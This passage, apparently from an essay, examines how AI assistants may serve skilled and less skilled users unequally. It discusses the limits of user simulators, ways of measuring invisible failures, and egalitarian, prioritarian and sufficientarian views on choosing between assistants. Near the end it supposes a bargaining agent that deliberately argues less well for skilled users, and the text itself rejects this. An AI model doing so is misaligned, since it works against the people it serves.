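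The simulated results had an average error of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. This gap is partly arithmetic, because the researchers had chosen tasks on which simulated users averaged 50 per cent, and one set of simulated results can't match two groups that differ by 11 points. It is also a practical problem, because a developer who tested only with the simulator would never have seen the difference between the groups.

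Telling a simulator to behave more like a person has not worked well. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale, where people compared with each other scored 92.7. *AutoSim* (2026) reports the same difficulty with simulated search users, who wrote 37.5 words per message where real users wrote 12.8. Instructions and examples shortened the messages, but a classifier could still easily tell them from real ones. Changing the simulator's weights closed the gap.

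That is the most promising result so far, though it comes from search, where users mostly ask for information and have few private facts to explain. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate people did no better than ordinary ones, apparently because they followed instructions for a complex role poorly. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that researchers who train assistants through simulation still mostly use role-playing models. Their assistants may therefore be learning to help people who need little help.

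To test for a gap, developers need simulators that match skilled and unskilled people separately, including the facts each group leaves out. A simulator of the average user would not be enough, even if it were realistic. Developers would have to collect each group's patterns from real conversations, then check the simulators against people whose conversations weren't used to build them.

### What to measure with real people

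Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to see whether the agents rank the same. A developer interested in inequality should also check whether the gap stays the same, because two assistants can keep their order while both serve unskilled people much worse than the simulation predicted.

Like the experiment on tenants' letters outlined earlier, such a trial could measure specification skill on separate tasks, bury the important facts in a messy file, and include a comparison group that uses its usual help. It should also record participants' income, education and first language, and randomly assign everyone outside the comparison group to the old or new assistant. It should track time, typing and unanswered questions too, since an assistant could equalise results by making less skilled users do much more work.

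Success is the hardest thing to measure. Customer-service tests of this kind usually check automatically whether the final database is correct. People judged that 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed this check were successful, and that 33 per cent of those that passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check has known faults, and it can't detect when an agent was right to refuse a request. But people can also be satisfied when the agent has failed, so their judgments can't simply replace the check.

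Experts who don't know which assistant a person used should therefore judge the results separately. An invisible failure is a case that the expert marks as failed and the user marks as fine. Suppose the assistant fails 40 of 100 less skilled users and 15 of 100 skilled ones, and ten of the failures in each group are noticed by the user. A satisfaction survey would show a 10 per cent failure rate in both groups, missing 30 failures among the less skilled users and 5 among the skilled ones. For a letter like Colin's, the researchers should also check a few months later whether anyone has repaired the wall.

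### Equality, priority or enough

Whether A or B is better depends on how much one person's gain should count against another's loss, which no trial can settle. Under B, less skilled users gain 5 points and skilled users lose 13 compared with A. Since the groups are the same size, B is better only if a point for a less skilled user counts more than 2.6 times as much as a point for a skilled one.

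An egalitarian may think it bad in itself that some people do worse than others for no good reason. The philosopher Derek Parfit raised the levelling-down objection to this view in his lecture *Equality or Priority?* (1991). If inequality is bad in itself, then replacing A with C is an improvement in one respect, even though it harms everybody and helps nobody. Parfit thought many people would find this hard to believe.

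Egalitarians have two main replies. One is that equality is only one of several things that matter, so C can be better in one respect and much worse overall. This is consistent, but it doesn't answer someone who sees nothing good about C. Larry Temkin's more ambitious reply is that a situation can be worse in some respect without being worse for anyone, for example if the wicked prosper more than saints. If that is possible for justice, it may be possible for equality too.

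Parfit described an alternative, the priority view, on which benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. He compared being worse off to being high on a mountain, where people find it harder to breathe whether or not others are lower down. On this view, the gap between Ruth and Colin doesn't matter in itself, so C has no advantage. The view supports B over A if the extra weight for worse-off people is large enough. Training on the worst-off group's reward is the extreme version, in which the smallest gain to the others justifies any loss to skilled users.

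Prioritarians give priority to people who are worse off, though, and someone can be well off and still write poor requests. A surgeon who writes careless messages is a less skilled user than a care worker who writes precise ones, so an assistant trained on the lowest-scoring skill group would put the surgeon first. Prioritarians therefore have reason to favour such training only if less skilled users tend to be worse off, and the evidence for that is weak. They might do better to focus on tasks where failure hurts poor people most, such as housing and benefits claims.

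Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that what matters is whether everyone has enough. If a letter needs a score of 60 to get a landlord to act, A and B are both acceptable, and A's higher average may decide between them. If it needs 72, only B works for everybody. If it needs 80, neither brings the less skilled group up to standard. This standard suits assistants rather well because many tasks have a natural threshold. A patient with a bleed around the brain needs to be told to go to hospital, and more elegant advice would add little. But someone has to set the threshold for every task, and a small change in it can reverse the choice between assistants.

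### Does it matter how people got the skill?

Ruth may have earned her advantage by taking a course or practising for months. Luck egalitarians, who object to inequality caused by bad luck but not to inequality caused by people's choices, might see nothing unfair in the part of the gap that reflects her effort. But effort and luck are hard to separate. A person with two jobs has less time to practise, and someone whose parents rented for years may have learned about notice periods from them.

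Even if Colin could have learned and chose not to, the penalty may be disproportionate. Elizabeth Anderson objected to luck egalitarianism in 1999 partly because it seems to permit leaving a careless, uninsured driver to die at the roadside. Losing a home over a badly worded request would be a similarly harsh penalty for not taking a prompting course. Ruth's effort is at best a reason not to make her results worse, and it doesn't justify withholding a question that would improve Colin's. The chapter on access and opportunity in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* treats inequality as a risk of both how developers design assistants and who can get one.

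### When users compete

When people compete, making skilled users worse off can help others, contrary to what the levelling-down objection assumes. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, in *Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods* (2006), discuss goods whose value to one person depends on how much others have, such as qualifications in a job market. Reducing what the better-off have of such a good can make the worse-off better off in absolute terms.

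Suppose Ruth and Colin apply for the same job, and the employer chooses whoever wrote the better letter. Ruth always gets the job if they use assistant A or B, but they have an equal chance with C. So C, which was the worst assistant for Colin's letter to his landlord, is the best for his job application. Someone who gives priority to the worse off could therefore prefer C without valuing equality for its own sake. The same reasoning applies when two agents divide a fixed sum.

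This still isn't a good reason to build C. The employer would get less informative letters, and might hire the worse candidate if the difference between the letters reflected a difference in ability. A bargaining agent that deliberately argued less well for skilled users would also work against the people who asked for its help. Developers can reduce the advantage more openly by interviewing every user before the agent bargains and by giving every agent the same preparation. In a competition, though, a rise in Colin's score doesn't show that he is better off, because Ruth's may have risen more. The trial would have to measure who got the job or what price they agreed.
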